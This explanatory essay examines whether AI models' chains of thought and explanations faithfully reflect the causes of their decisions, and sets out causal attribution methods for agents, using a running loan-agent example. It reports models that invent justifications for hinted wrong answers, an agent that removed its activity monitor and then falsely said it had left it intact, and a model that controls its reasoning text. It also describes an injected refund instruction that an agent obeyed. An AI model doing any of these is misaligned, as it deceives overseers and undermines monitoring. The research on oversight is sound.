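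How much the model's answer depended on its chain of thought varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one set of elementary science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without writing any reasoning, so it had little need for reasoning on them.

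These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which Cheah and colleagues call causal faithfulness. A text can pass and still be a poor description of how the model reached its answer. TecnoAndroid reports a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University that shows why. A person works on a problem at a blackboard but loses her memory every ten seconds, and before each lapse she may write down one word. After each lapse, she continues from the problem and the words on the board. The words she writes are essential to the solution, but none of them records what she was thinking during the ten seconds before she wrote it.

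Activation patching examines the model's computation during those ten seconds. An engineer runs the agent on the district B form and saves its activations. She then runs the district A form, replaces the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and sees whether the refusal turns into an approval. If it does, those activations carry whatever made the difference. She can make the same replacement while the agent writes its letter and see whether the letter changes too. If the district affects the decision through activations that have no effect on the letter, the letter is unlikely to report how the decision was made. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria apply activation patching to explanations in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. The technique requires access to the model's internals, and the replacement, like any edit to activations, may change more than the district.

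### How untrained models score

In the broadest survey, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, inserting 20,000 adjectives and adverbs into each of three datasets. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure they used.

Even large models sometimes gave unfaithful explanations. Qwen 2.5 72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while somebody entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open, and its explanation was that he might be sweeping inside. When the word "greyish" was added before "building", it assigned a 93.8% probability to his being outdoors, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies it. That explanation did not mention the building's colour, although adding the colour had changed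 the answer.

Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger and more capable models producing less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A larger model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, so changing that reasoning has little effect on its answer, but it may still be better at identifying which words in the question influenced it. A claim that faithfulness rises or falls with scale therefore needs to specify the kind of test.

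Siegel and colleagues also doubt that their encouraging results carry over to the cases people worry about. Most of their tasks have one natural route to the answer. A model that takes this route and has learned to give explanations people find natural will describe its reasoning correctly without introspecting. When the real cause is something people would disapprove of, such as a postcode, the natural explanation is wrong. Scores on common-sense questions could therefore overstate how faithfully the model would explain loan decisions.

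Smaller recent models mostly score close to zero. Cheah and colleagues tested two of them before any training for faithfulness, on data in which half the factors were decisive. For inserted words, Phi-CCT was 0.048 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.210 for Qwen3 8B. For hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, the scores were 0.038 and 0.058. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.04, so in three of the four cases, what the model mentioned was hardly related to what swayed it.

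Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers detect mentions. Cheah and colleagues search the explanation for variants of the inserted word, which they acknowledge can miss a paraphrase. This seems to have happened in one of their own examples, where their program recorded no mention. They inserted "smilingly" into a sentence about a model at a photo shoot, and Qwen3 8B changed its answer, explaining that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", which nothing earlier in the text had established.

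For models that read images as well as text, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports correlations between what explanations mention and shifts in the probability of an answer. The averages on two datasets were 0.303 and 0.264 for explanations written after the answer, compared with 0.200 and 0.129 for reasoning written before it. The later explanations scored higher in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, which is evidence against assuming that reasoning is more faithful because it comes first. Chen and colleagues also found a small advantage for later explanations in GPT-4 in 2023. Even the higher averages are slightly below the 0.35 scored by the invented bank, whose letters missed 30 of 50 decisive factors.

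### Whether the tests measure faithfulness at all

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, note that the process behind a model's prediction is usually unknown. A researcher who inserts a word into the input and reads the explanation compares the model's outputs only with each other. As Cheah and colleagues summarise the objection, many supposed tests of faithfulness check whether those outputs are consistent without examining the mechanism that produced them.

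Two lending agents could make the same decision and write the same letter for every possible form, but for different reasons. One might refuse applicants from district A because it has learned figures about defaults there, and the other because the district's name resembles that of a town in a famous fraud case. Tests that add hints or insert words cannot tell the agents apart, even though a letter citing default figures would be true of only the first.

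The objection seems right about mechanisms, but it is weaker against causal explanations in the sense used here. The engineer can establish that the postcode decided a case by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes, without knowing which activations carried it. A letter that cites the postcode if and only if it was decisive faithfully explains what would have had to be different, though it may not explain what happened inside the model. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use observable influence as a stand-in for internal computation that they cannot see.

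Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint tests for a different reason. They argue that an explanation that leaves something out may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can list everything that went into a computation spread over billions of parameters. They first reproduced the poor results. In three small models, across three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that omitted the hint.

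One test, a form of Lanham and colleagues' dots test, replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed, and in one setting 60% did. The other test, FUR, retrains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts FUR could be applied to had a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on the dots test and badly on FUR, so even the tests that Zaman and Srivastava prefer give conflicting results. Sun makes the more general point that no single measure is enough for every task.

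Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. In the bank example, the engineer pastes the reasoning that the agent wrote for a district B form under the district A form. If the agent's chance of refusing rises, the postcode is acting directly. She then pastes the reasoning written for district A under the district B form. If the chance of refusing rises now, the postcode has acted through the reasoning, because district A's postcode is no longer on the form. Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects using only chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, the effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the hint had influenced the answer by changing what the model wrote.

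A further argument is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava let a model answer many times and calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma's score came close to 90% at 16 attempts, and they took the rise as a sign that the omissions were mostly due to compression. But the score must rise with k whenever some attempts mention the hint and others don't. A model that mentions it in 8 of 128 attempts scores 6% with one attempt and 67% with sixteen. They reply that the scores barely rose for two other kinds of hint, which they would not expect if mentions were just luck. But the curve would also be flat if the small models almost never mentioned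 those hints. Besides, an applicant gets only one letter, rather than sixteen. Lack of space also seems unlikely to be the main problem, since the models in Anthropic's study wrote more when they left the hint out.

These measurements are rough. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether each text mentioned the hint. When they checked its judgments by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones. Their main comparison still held when they repeated it on texts that contained no hint words. But a judge that misses most real mentions makes explanations look less faithful than they are, so the 80% figure is somewhat doubtful.

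Suppose Zaman and Srivastava are right about everything. The applicant's postcode leads the agent to write that £31,000 is a modest income, that instalments on £8,000 would be a strain, and that caution is wise, and this reasoning leads to the refusal. The text took part in the decision in their sense, but the applicant still can't learn from it that her postcode mattered. The omitted factor is never a minor detail in the hint tests, because they only look at cases in which it changed the answer.

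Zaman and Srivastava also argue that failing an explanation for omitting one chosen factor imposes the researcher's view of which factors deserve a mention, and that this view is closer to a standard of plausibility than of faithfulness. Many entries on a bank's form could have changed its decision, and no letter explaining the decision could list them all. But someone has to choose which to include, and the bank has good reason to put a postcode near the top of the list. Much of the disagreement disappears when two claims are separated. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but they deny that omitting the hint proves the rest of the reasoning false.

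Some explanations invent a reason, which can't be excused as merely leaving one out. In another part of its study, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. According to TechRepublic, the models then wrote long, fictional accounts of why the wrong answer was right.

### Reasoning text as evidence in 2026

Companies now use chains of thought to supervise agents as well as to explain them, so the dispute has some practical importance. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of cases where another, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the record of actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought.

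The reasoning may have led the checker to dismiss its suspicions, much as persuasive details led Hong and Roth's volunteers to abandon correct guesses. But OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, and the institute warns that models from one family may miss the same problems. In other tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reading the chain of thought helped to catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

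GPT-6 Astra also has more control over the text of its reasoning than its predecessors had. Evaluations published in September 2026 tested whether models could follow constraints on that text. On passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), TecnoAndroid reports, GPT-6 Astra met the constraints 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It could even describe an everyday scene, apparently unrelated to the question, and still give the correct answer. These results don't measure faithfulness or show that the model hides its reasons in ordinary use. But they weaken one reason to trust the text, which was that a model had to work through the problem there and could not easily write something else.

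An agent's account of what it did can also be factually wrong. TecnoAndroid describes an incident on 6 October in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a component that monitored its activity while changing some code, then said it had left the component intact. Engineers can check the code to see whether the component is there, but to find out why the agent removed it, they would have to rerun the task with something changed.

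## The view that causes should be computed from outside by intervention

An engineer can find out what affects an agent's decision by rerunning the task with something changed, without relying on the agent's own account. Suppose the lending agent refuses an application in 95 of 100 runs with a district A postcode, and in 10 of 100 runs with a district B postcode. The postcode then affects the decision, whatever the agent's letter says about it and however much control the agent has over the text of its reasoning.

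The engineer also makes assumptions, but she can write them down: which factor she changed, what value she gave it and what she held fixed. A critic can dispute any of these choices and repeat the experiment with a different one. The assumptions behind trusting a model's explanation of its own decision are much harder to state, because nobody knows how the model came to write it.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) propose two ways to run such experiments on text. Both need only a model's outputs, so a bank choosing a lending agent to buy could run the same altered applications through several and compare how strongly each responds to the postcode.

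### The effect of one concept on one decision

Retyping a postcode is easy because it has its own field on the form. If the bank also asks applicants to write a few paragraphs about themselves, the district becomes a concept spread across the text, like the concepts that *Walk the Talk?* tests. A concept's effect on one decision, the individual causal concept effect, is the change in the model's output when only the concept changes:

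ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x)

Here x is the original text, f gives the model's output, and the concept C changes from c to c′. The E stands for an average, because one could write the altered text in many ways. If the agent gives the applicant's statement a 90% chance of refusal, and versions set in district B average 30%, the effect is −60 percentage points. The corresponding effect across all applicants is

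CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

"Only the concept changes" is harder to define than it looks. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a patient writes to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste, and a program suggests diagnoses. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so an experimenter who removes the cough from the message should leave the loss of taste in. But a bad cough can itself cause a sore throat. If she removes the cough and keeps the sore throat, she measures the cough's direct effect on the diagnosis. If she removes the sore throat too, she measures the total effect. The doctor might want to know either. To tell the two effects apart, the experimenter needs a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect which.

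### Writing a counterfactual text or finding one

The first method in Gat and colleagues' study uses a language model to write the altered text. The prompt specifies which concept to change, which concepts to hold fixed and, optionally, which may change as a consequence. The method then runs the model under study on the original and altered texts and takes the difference between its outputs as the estimated effect.

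This is slow and expensive with thousands of texts, and a bank may not want to send its customers' statements to another company's server. The second method, matching, searches a set of existing texts for one that has the new value and otherwise resembles the original. One of the study's examples is the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To estimate the effect of good service, one could compare it with "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." Both reviews praise the food and the surroundings, so the main difference is the service.

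To find such pairs, a small network φ turns each text into a list of numbers. The match for x is the candidate with the highest similarity score s:

m(x) = argmax s(φ(x), φ(x′)), over stored texts x′ with C = c′

Gat and colleagues trained the network to rank four kinds of text from most to least similar to the original: rewrites that changed the right concept, existing texts that agreed on the concepts to hold fixed, rewrites that changed the wrong concept, and poor matches. A language model wrote the rewrites for training but isn't needed afterwards, so matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generation.

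They tested both methods on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten reviews to change the food, service, ambiance or noise. The error is the distance between the effect a method estimates and the effect measured with the human rewrite, averaged over 24 changes and five sentiment models. ChatGPT, given three examples, did clearly better than matching, with an error of 0.30. Learned matching had an error of 0.52, only modestly better than the 0.66 from randomly picking a review with the right value. Averaging over ten rewrites or matches lowered these errors to 0.28, 0.46 and 0.54 respectively. When the researchers added the human rewrites to the store, the matching error dropped to 0.09, so the network could evidently identify good matches but seldom had one available among ordinary reviews.

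### Scoring the estimates against a known structure

A human rewrite is only a guess at what the review would have been. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced such guesses with texts generated from a structural causal model they had written themselves. For a dataset on screening job applicants, the model's equations linked concepts such as gender, education and work experience. They drew values from the equations and had GPT-4o turn them into a personal statement, using a given persona and template. To make the counterfactual, they changed one concept, recomputed everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write again with the same persona, template and random draws. This procedure literally carries out abduction, action and prediction. Their other two datasets contain patients' posts about symptoms and interviews with nurses about violence at work.

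On these texts, the ranking of the two methods reversed. Averaged over five models and three datasets, rewriting by a language model had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best kind of matching. The researchers also measured order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. Matching scored 0.74 and rewriting 0.49, which is about chance level. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study that found the opposite ranking. They explain the reversal by arguing that people and language models both edit by making small changes to the text, so CEBaB had rewarded models for imitating human editors.

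The comparison is probably a little unfair to rewriting. In the job dataset, gender affects education through the equations, so changing the gender may also change the education. A language model asked to rewrite the statement can't determine how much the education should change in this artificial world. The matched texts come from the same equations, so they already reflect these relationships. The best matching method also relies on a small network trained to predict the same label as the models under study. Its error was only 0.16 on a similar small network but 0.48 on GPT-4o, compared with 0.58 for rewriting.

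When GPT-4o screened job applicants, both methods also left race out of their top three causes, much as the bank's letter left out the postcode. An employer would urgently want to know about race. The three concepts with the largest average effects were work experience, education and race. Matching listed education, work experience and age, while rewriting listed education, work experience and socioeconomic status. The researchers know that race belonged in the top three because they had run the full intervention, so the failure counts against the approximations, not against intervention itself.

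### Edits that change too much and lists that leave things out

Rewriting a text to change one concept usually changes something else. In a second benchmark, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit tweets to sound as if different people had written them. When asked to make the writer of one tweet a farmer, GPT-4 put her "out in the fields", but it also changed "stepmom" to "ma" and added "Gosh". If a program classifies the edited tweet differently, either the farming or the folksy wording could be the cause.

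The researchers have partial remedies. Gat and colleagues used small classifiers to discard training rewrites in which another concept had changed. Averaging over several rewrites also helps, because each is likely to have different accidental changes. Toker and colleagues had annotators check their generated pairs, and they judged the pairs to be realistic variants that differed in one concept. But such a check covers only the concepts on the researchers' list, and the list for the tweets didn't include manner of speech.

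The choice of which factors to list matters even when every edit is clean. If an engineer leaves the district off her list, she may attribute some of its effect to income, because statements rewritten to make applicants richer may also give them addresses on better streets.

Gat and colleagues accept that their methods need a causal graph, which an expert usually has to draw. They reply that any accurate causal estimate needs one, and that the work is worthwhile in fields such as medicine. They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always put effects in the right order, whereas a method that uses only observed data can get the order wrong if there is a hidden common cause. But the proof assumes that the approximations give the same prediction, on average, as the true intervention would. The coin-toss score in *LIBERTy* suggests that real rewrites can fall well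 short of this.

Their reply still seems right about the graph, because people can at least inspect a stated graph and argue about what it omits. The objection about messy edits is weak when the input is a form, because changing the postcode field leaves every other field alone. Intervention is therefore most trustworthy on structured inputs and needs much more care with free text.

### Responsibility for a planned action

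Many systems take a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A planner uses this model to compute a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

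Nashed and colleagues turn that computation into a structural causal model and search it for the variables whose values caused an action. In their example, a self-driving car has been waiting behind a truck for a long time. The cause might be part of the current state, such as an oncoming car, or it might be a heavy penalty for crossing into the other lane or a high estimated probability that the truck will soon move. Earlier methods usually examined only one component of the planner, such as the rewards, while this one can examine any of them. A template then turns the identified variables into a sentence for the passenger.

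Their algorithm, Mean RESP, scores variables by responsibility and works with several definitions of the term. A well-known one, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, sets responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other factors that must change before changing this factor alters the outcome. For the applicant with both a district A postcode and an old default, reversing the refusal requires changing both factors, so k = 1 for each and each has a responsibility of 1/2. An exact search often takes too much computation, so Mean RESP can also estimate the scores by sampling.

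In a user study, people preferred these explanations to those from existing heuristic systems by a statistically significant margin, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible. The better argument that they are faithful is that a planner's equations are available, so the causal model can represent the computation that produced the action. A lending agent built on a language model has no written table of rewards and probabilities. Mean RESP can also be applied to neural networks, but as Nashed and colleagues point out, a network that has learned a policy doesn't represent its rewards or transitions explicitly, so no method can use them in an explanation.

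### Dividing an outcome between agents

When several agents work together, changing one at a time can assign too much credit. Suppose the bank has one agent that collects records and another that decides on loans. To test them, the engineer replaces one or both with a program that acts at random, then counts how many of 100 applications the system handles correctly.

| Agents left in place | Applications handled correctly |
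|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Records agent only | 50 |
| Decision agent only | 60 |
| Both | 90 |

Replacing the records agent reduces the number of correct decisions by 30 (from 90 to 60), and replacing the decision agent reduces it by 40 (from 90 to 50). These reductions add up to 70, but the two agents together improved the result by only 40. Some of the improvement is counted twice because good records are useful only to an agent that reads them properly.

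Shapley values share out exactly the total, here by averaging each agent's contribution over the orders in which the agents could join. If the records agent joins first it adds 0, and if it joins second it adds 30, so it gets 15. The decision agent adds 10 or 40 and gets 25. The sum is now 40. For n agents, agent i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [Y(S ∪ {i}) − Y(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i, and Y(S) is the outcome when only the agents in S are in place.

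*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model learned from records of the agents' behaviour. It replaces an agent's actions with random ones and uses the model to simulate how the other agents and the environment would respond. It repeats this for different groups of agents to calculate the Shapley values. Using random actions as the baseline is an assumption, and comparing an agent with one that does nothing might give a different score.

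Weinberg tested the method on 90 episodes from four small simulations with two or three agents each. In one simulation, two agents cross a five-by-five grid and earn a bonus if they reach their goals together. The method gave the more skilled agent a score of 5.33 and the other 4.87. Scores varied little between repeated runs, but no test compared them with causes known in advance, so they could be stable and still wrong.

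The reported figures are also inconsistent. One part of the paper reports that replacing one grid agent at a time gave effects of 4.20 and 5.80, and that the Shapley step produced a fairer division by moving them closer together. Exact Shapley values can't do that with two agents, because the gap before and after the step always equals the difference between what each agent achieves alone. In the bank example, the gap is 10 both times. Another part gives the replacement effects as 4.87 and 5.33, identical to the Shapley values, in which case the Shapley step changed nothing. In a traffic-light simulation, a table shows all three agents making the outcome worse, but the discussion describes them as helpful. The speed comparison with other methods uses running times that Weinberg estimated from published results. *MACIE* therefore offers little evidence that its attributions are accurate, though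 it clearly illustrates how to combine the two ideas.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies a similar combination to language-model agents and reports that changes based on its attributions made the agents succeed more often. This is a more useful check than stability, but judging the attributions would also require knowing how much other sensible changes would have helped.

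### Counterfactuals that nobody runs

Rerunning a long task takes a lot of time and compute, and as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) observes, the new run may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid the rerun by having a language model predict how it would go. Their method, A2P, gives the model a numbered log of a failed task and a three-step prompt.

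Suppose the lending agent refused a loan it should have approved, and the log shows that it treated a monthly income as a yearly one. In the abduction step, the model infers a hidden cause, perhaps that the agent assumed all incomes on file were yearly. In the action step, it specifies the smallest correction, multiplying the figure by twelve. In the prediction step, it writes out the next three to five turns as they might have gone and judges whether the task would succeed. The model repeats these steps for each possible error and names the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed.

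Weng and colleagues tested A2P on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs in which annotators had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the agent systems behind 126 of the logs. The other 58 come from a carefully engineered system, and some are 130 steps long. For the baseline, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, received the whole log and a plain request to find the mistake. A2P identified the right step in 47.46% of the 126 logs, compared with 16.67% for the baseline, and in 29.31% of the 58 logs (17 logs), compared with 12.07% (7 logs). A2P took about 25% more time and text than the baseline.

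These are large improvements, though A2P still named the wrong step more often than the right one. Weng and colleagues also advise readers to treat the findings with caution because an AI system did about 95% of the work, including the experiments, analysis and writing.

A2P uses causal vocabulary but makes no intervention in the sense used here. Nobody corrects the step and reruns the agents, so the claim that the correction would have worked is only a language model's prediction. Computing causes from outside was supposed to avoid relying on unverified model output, but A2P still relies on it, from a different model. The benchmark doesn't test whether the correction would have worked either, because it scores answers by their agreement with the annotators.

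A model might match a benchmark's labels without any causal reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) proposes to test for this by training a simple predictor that scores each step using only its text, its position and the length of the log. In one example, an agent claims that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step reported that the agent couldn't find it. The predictor can't detect this contradiction because it never compares steps. If it still does well on a benchmark, many of the answers can be predicted from surface cues, and a language model's high score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. Some of these cues may come from how the benchmark was built, for example when inserted errors interrupt an agent's usual pattern of reasoning.

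Accuracy also depends on the layout of the log. Weng and colleagues found that step-level accuracy fell sharply when they removed the step numbers, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that results depend on how one represents the log and moves through it. These benchmarks therefore partly measure how well a model navigates a long document. Researchers often report agent accuracy too, but as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, this is a coarser measure, because a model gets credit for naming the right agent even when it picks the wrong step.

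A2P does at least propose a specific correction at a specific step, which an engineer can try. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that actually runs its counterfactuals, by generating a step again many times and recording how the outcomes change. Its developers tested it on artificial systems with planted causes. In a three-step system whose middle step decided the outcome, the tool identified that step. In a system where two steps interacted, its one-step-at-a-time estimates added up to more than the true total, as they did for the bank's two agents. An engineer with a 130-step log could combine the two approaches by using A2P to suggest a few suspicious steps and then replaying only those, to save computation.

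## Which step of an agent caused the outcome

When an engineer replays one step of an agent's run, she has to decide how to handle the steps after it. She can let the agent decide them again with new random draws, have it decide them again with the original draws, or force it to repeat its original actions. These methods measure different things and can identify different steps as the cause of the same run's outcome.

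*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how far the answers can diverge, using a four-step chain simple enough to solve by hand. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results concern artificial chains and probability distributions rather than deployed agents. They show that a measure can go wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. Even so, a measure that goes wrong on four steps needs checking before anyone trusts it on 130 steps.

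### What replaying a step involves

Mahale borrows the basic operations from Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, which treats a run as a sequence of states, actions and tool results ending in an outcome score between 0 and 1. An engineer can intervene on a step in five ways:

- resample it, so that the same model chooses again from the same state
- force a particular action
- replace what a tool returned
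- edit the history that the model sees
- swap in a different model from that step onwards

Retyping the postcode edits the history, whereas resampling leaves the situation unchanged. Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to choose at that step.

Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah considers it a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier.

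Resampling alone doesn't identify the decision that caused the outcome, because when an engineer resamples an early step and lets the run continue, the agent also makes all its later choices again. An early step with no influence of its own then seems to matter, because resampling it gives the agent another chance at the step that did. Shah handles this with a commitment rule that selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Resampling after that step no longer turns a failed run into a successful one.

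### Four steps, scored in different ways

A loan application can illustrate Mahale's chain. The lending agent first picks one of two letter templates at random. It then finds two credit records under the applicant's name, one showing an old default and one clean, and retrieves one at random. Next, it decides at random whether to save a note in its log. Finally, it recommends refusal or approval to the bank's software.

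The template and the note have no effect on the outcome, which is a refusal score from 0 to 1. Write 1 for the record with the default and 0 for the clean one, and write 1 for a recommendation to refuse and 0 for one to approve. The agent draws a random number u between 0 and 1 when it makes its recommendation. Then

- recommendation = record if u < q; otherwise 1 − record
- score = w × record + (1 − w) × recommendation

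With q = 0.9, the recommendation follows the record nine times in ten and contradicts it otherwise. With w = 0.5, the record and the recommendation each contribute half the score. In the run under investigation, the agent retrieved the record with the default, drew u = 0.77 and recommended refusal, so the score was 1.

Let y be the actual score, Y the score on a rerun, aₖ the action at step k, and a′ₖ the resampled action. Mahale defines four quantities:

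- total effect with fresh randomness = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), new random draws at later steps] − y
- total effect with the original randomness = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), original random draws at later steps] − y
- direct effect = E[Y | do(aₖ = a′ₖ), original actions at later steps] − y
- mediated effect = total effect with the original randomness − direct effect

If the engineer resamples the retrieval and uses fresh randomness afterwards, the agent gets the record with the default half the time and recommends refusal half the time. The score then averages 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1, or −0.50. If she resamples the template instead, the agent again retrieves a record at random and the score again averages 0.5. The template therefore also gets −0.50, although it has no influence on the score. Resampling the note likewise makes the agent draw its recommendation again, so the note gets the same −0.05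 as the recommendation.

Mahale proves that on every run of the chain, the template ties with the retrieval and the note ties with the recommendation. More reruns would therefore measure the ties more precisely but would not break them.

The ties disappear if the agent reuses its original random draws. With a new template, it retrieves the same record and makes the same recommendation, so the template's effect is exactly 0. With a new record, u is still 0.77, so the recommendation follows the new record. The score is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the retrieval's effect is still −0.50.

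The engineer finds the direct effect of the retrieval by holding the recommendation at refusal, whichever record the agent gets. The score is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 came from the retrieval's effect on the recommendation.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
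| Template | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Note | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Pinning can force the agent into a run it would seldom produce. When the resampled record is clean, the engineer still makes the agent recommend refusal, which it would do with a clean record only one time in ten. The direct effect therefore depends partly on an unlikely run. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the pinned actions are whenever the resampled action differs from the original, and treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when those actions are implausible.

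The idea of a direct effect comes from medical statistics. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces it to a 1992 paper by Robins and Sander Greenland, and gives the example of how much quitting smoking affects heart attacks through routes other than blood pressure. Judea Pearl later renamed it the natural direct effect.

Mahale slightly overstates the case in complaining that researchers have built attribution for agents without consulting this literature on mediation, meaning how effects pass through intermediate steps. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) had already drawn on it in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* to split up effects in systems with several agents, while holding the random factors at values inferred from the actual run. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI adviser treat a patient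 with sepsis, and the treatment fails. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 45.6% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

The split matters for blame because a clinician can be expected to know what a drug does to a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the patient's new condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate that a clinician who is not expected to predict the AI's response would bear 73.5% of the blame for that action instead of all of it.

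They also found, in a simulated delivery task, that the effect through later actions and the effect with later actions held fixed didn't add up to the total effect. Mahale's figures always add up, but only because Mahale defines the mediated effect as the total minus the effect with later actions held fixed. Any interaction between the two routes is therefore counted in the mediated effect.

### When the decisive retrieval scores zero

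When the original randomness is reused, the template and the note both score 0. However, on about one run in ten, a step with a score of 0 still affected the outcome.

Suppose u was 0.95 instead of 0.77. The agent retrieved the record with the default but went against it and recommended approval, so the score was 0.5. The engineer resamples the retrieval and keeps u at 0.95. If the agent now retrieves the clean record, it goes against that one too and recommends refusal, and the score is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is therefore 0, like the template's. But if she pins the recommendation at approval, the clean record lowers the score to 0. Averaged over both records, the direct effect is −0.25.

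More reruns would not help, because the direct and mediated effects cancel exactly. Resampling with fresh randomness would not help either, because the average score is also 0.5. In 9.74% of Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs, u was high enough for this to happen.

Mahale treats the zero as a failure of the measure, but I think it is defensible under the definition of a causal explanation used here. The other record would have produced the same score, so the choice of record made no difference to that run's outcome. It would be wrong to infer that the retrieval had no influence, because it had two influences that cancelled out, much as an applicant's postcode and old default can each hide the other's effect when an engineer changes one at a time.

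The retrieval's total effect can be exactly zero only when w = 0.5, and it was never zero at the five other weights Mahale tried. But a weight close to 0.5 can make the retrieval look unimportant. With w = 0.6 and u = 0.95, its total effect is only −0.10, while its direct effect is −0.30. An engineer who ranked steps by total effect would put the recommendation first, at +0.36.

A step can also score 0 because the agent always makes the same choice there. If q is 1, the recommendation always follows the record, so resampling it always returns the same answer and all its effects are 0. Mahale treats this as a missing measurement rather than evidence of no influence, and advises engineers to check how often resampling changes the action.

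Resampling reveals less when a bias is more consistent, so it could hide the kind of bias that a bank should worry about. An agent that refuses every applicant from district A will refuse again whenever the engineer resamples its decision. To detect the bias, she would have to edit the postcode or force an approval, which are among Shah's other operations.

### Two rules that blame different steps

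Mahale applied Shah's commitment rule to 60 runs of the chain and compared it with a rule that selects the step with the largest total effect under the original randomness. The commitment rule selected the recommendation in all 60 runs. The other rule selected the retrieval in 52 runs and the recommendation in the remaining 8.

The commitment rule selects the recommendation because the outcome isn't settled until that step. Even with the default on the record, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of recommending approval, so deciding again at the last step could still lower the score. The original-randomness rule usually selects the retrieval because the recommendation mostly follows the record. The remaining eight runs are close to the number expected to have the high value of u that makes the retrieval score 0. On such a run, the recommendation has an effect of 0.45 in either direction, so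 both rules select it.

Both answers can be useful to the bank. It should look at the recommendation to learn where a last check could have stopped a bad refusal, and at the retrieval to learn where the trouble started and why the agent had two records for one applicant. Mahale claims only that anyone who reports an attribution must specify which question it answers, not that Shah's rule is wrong.

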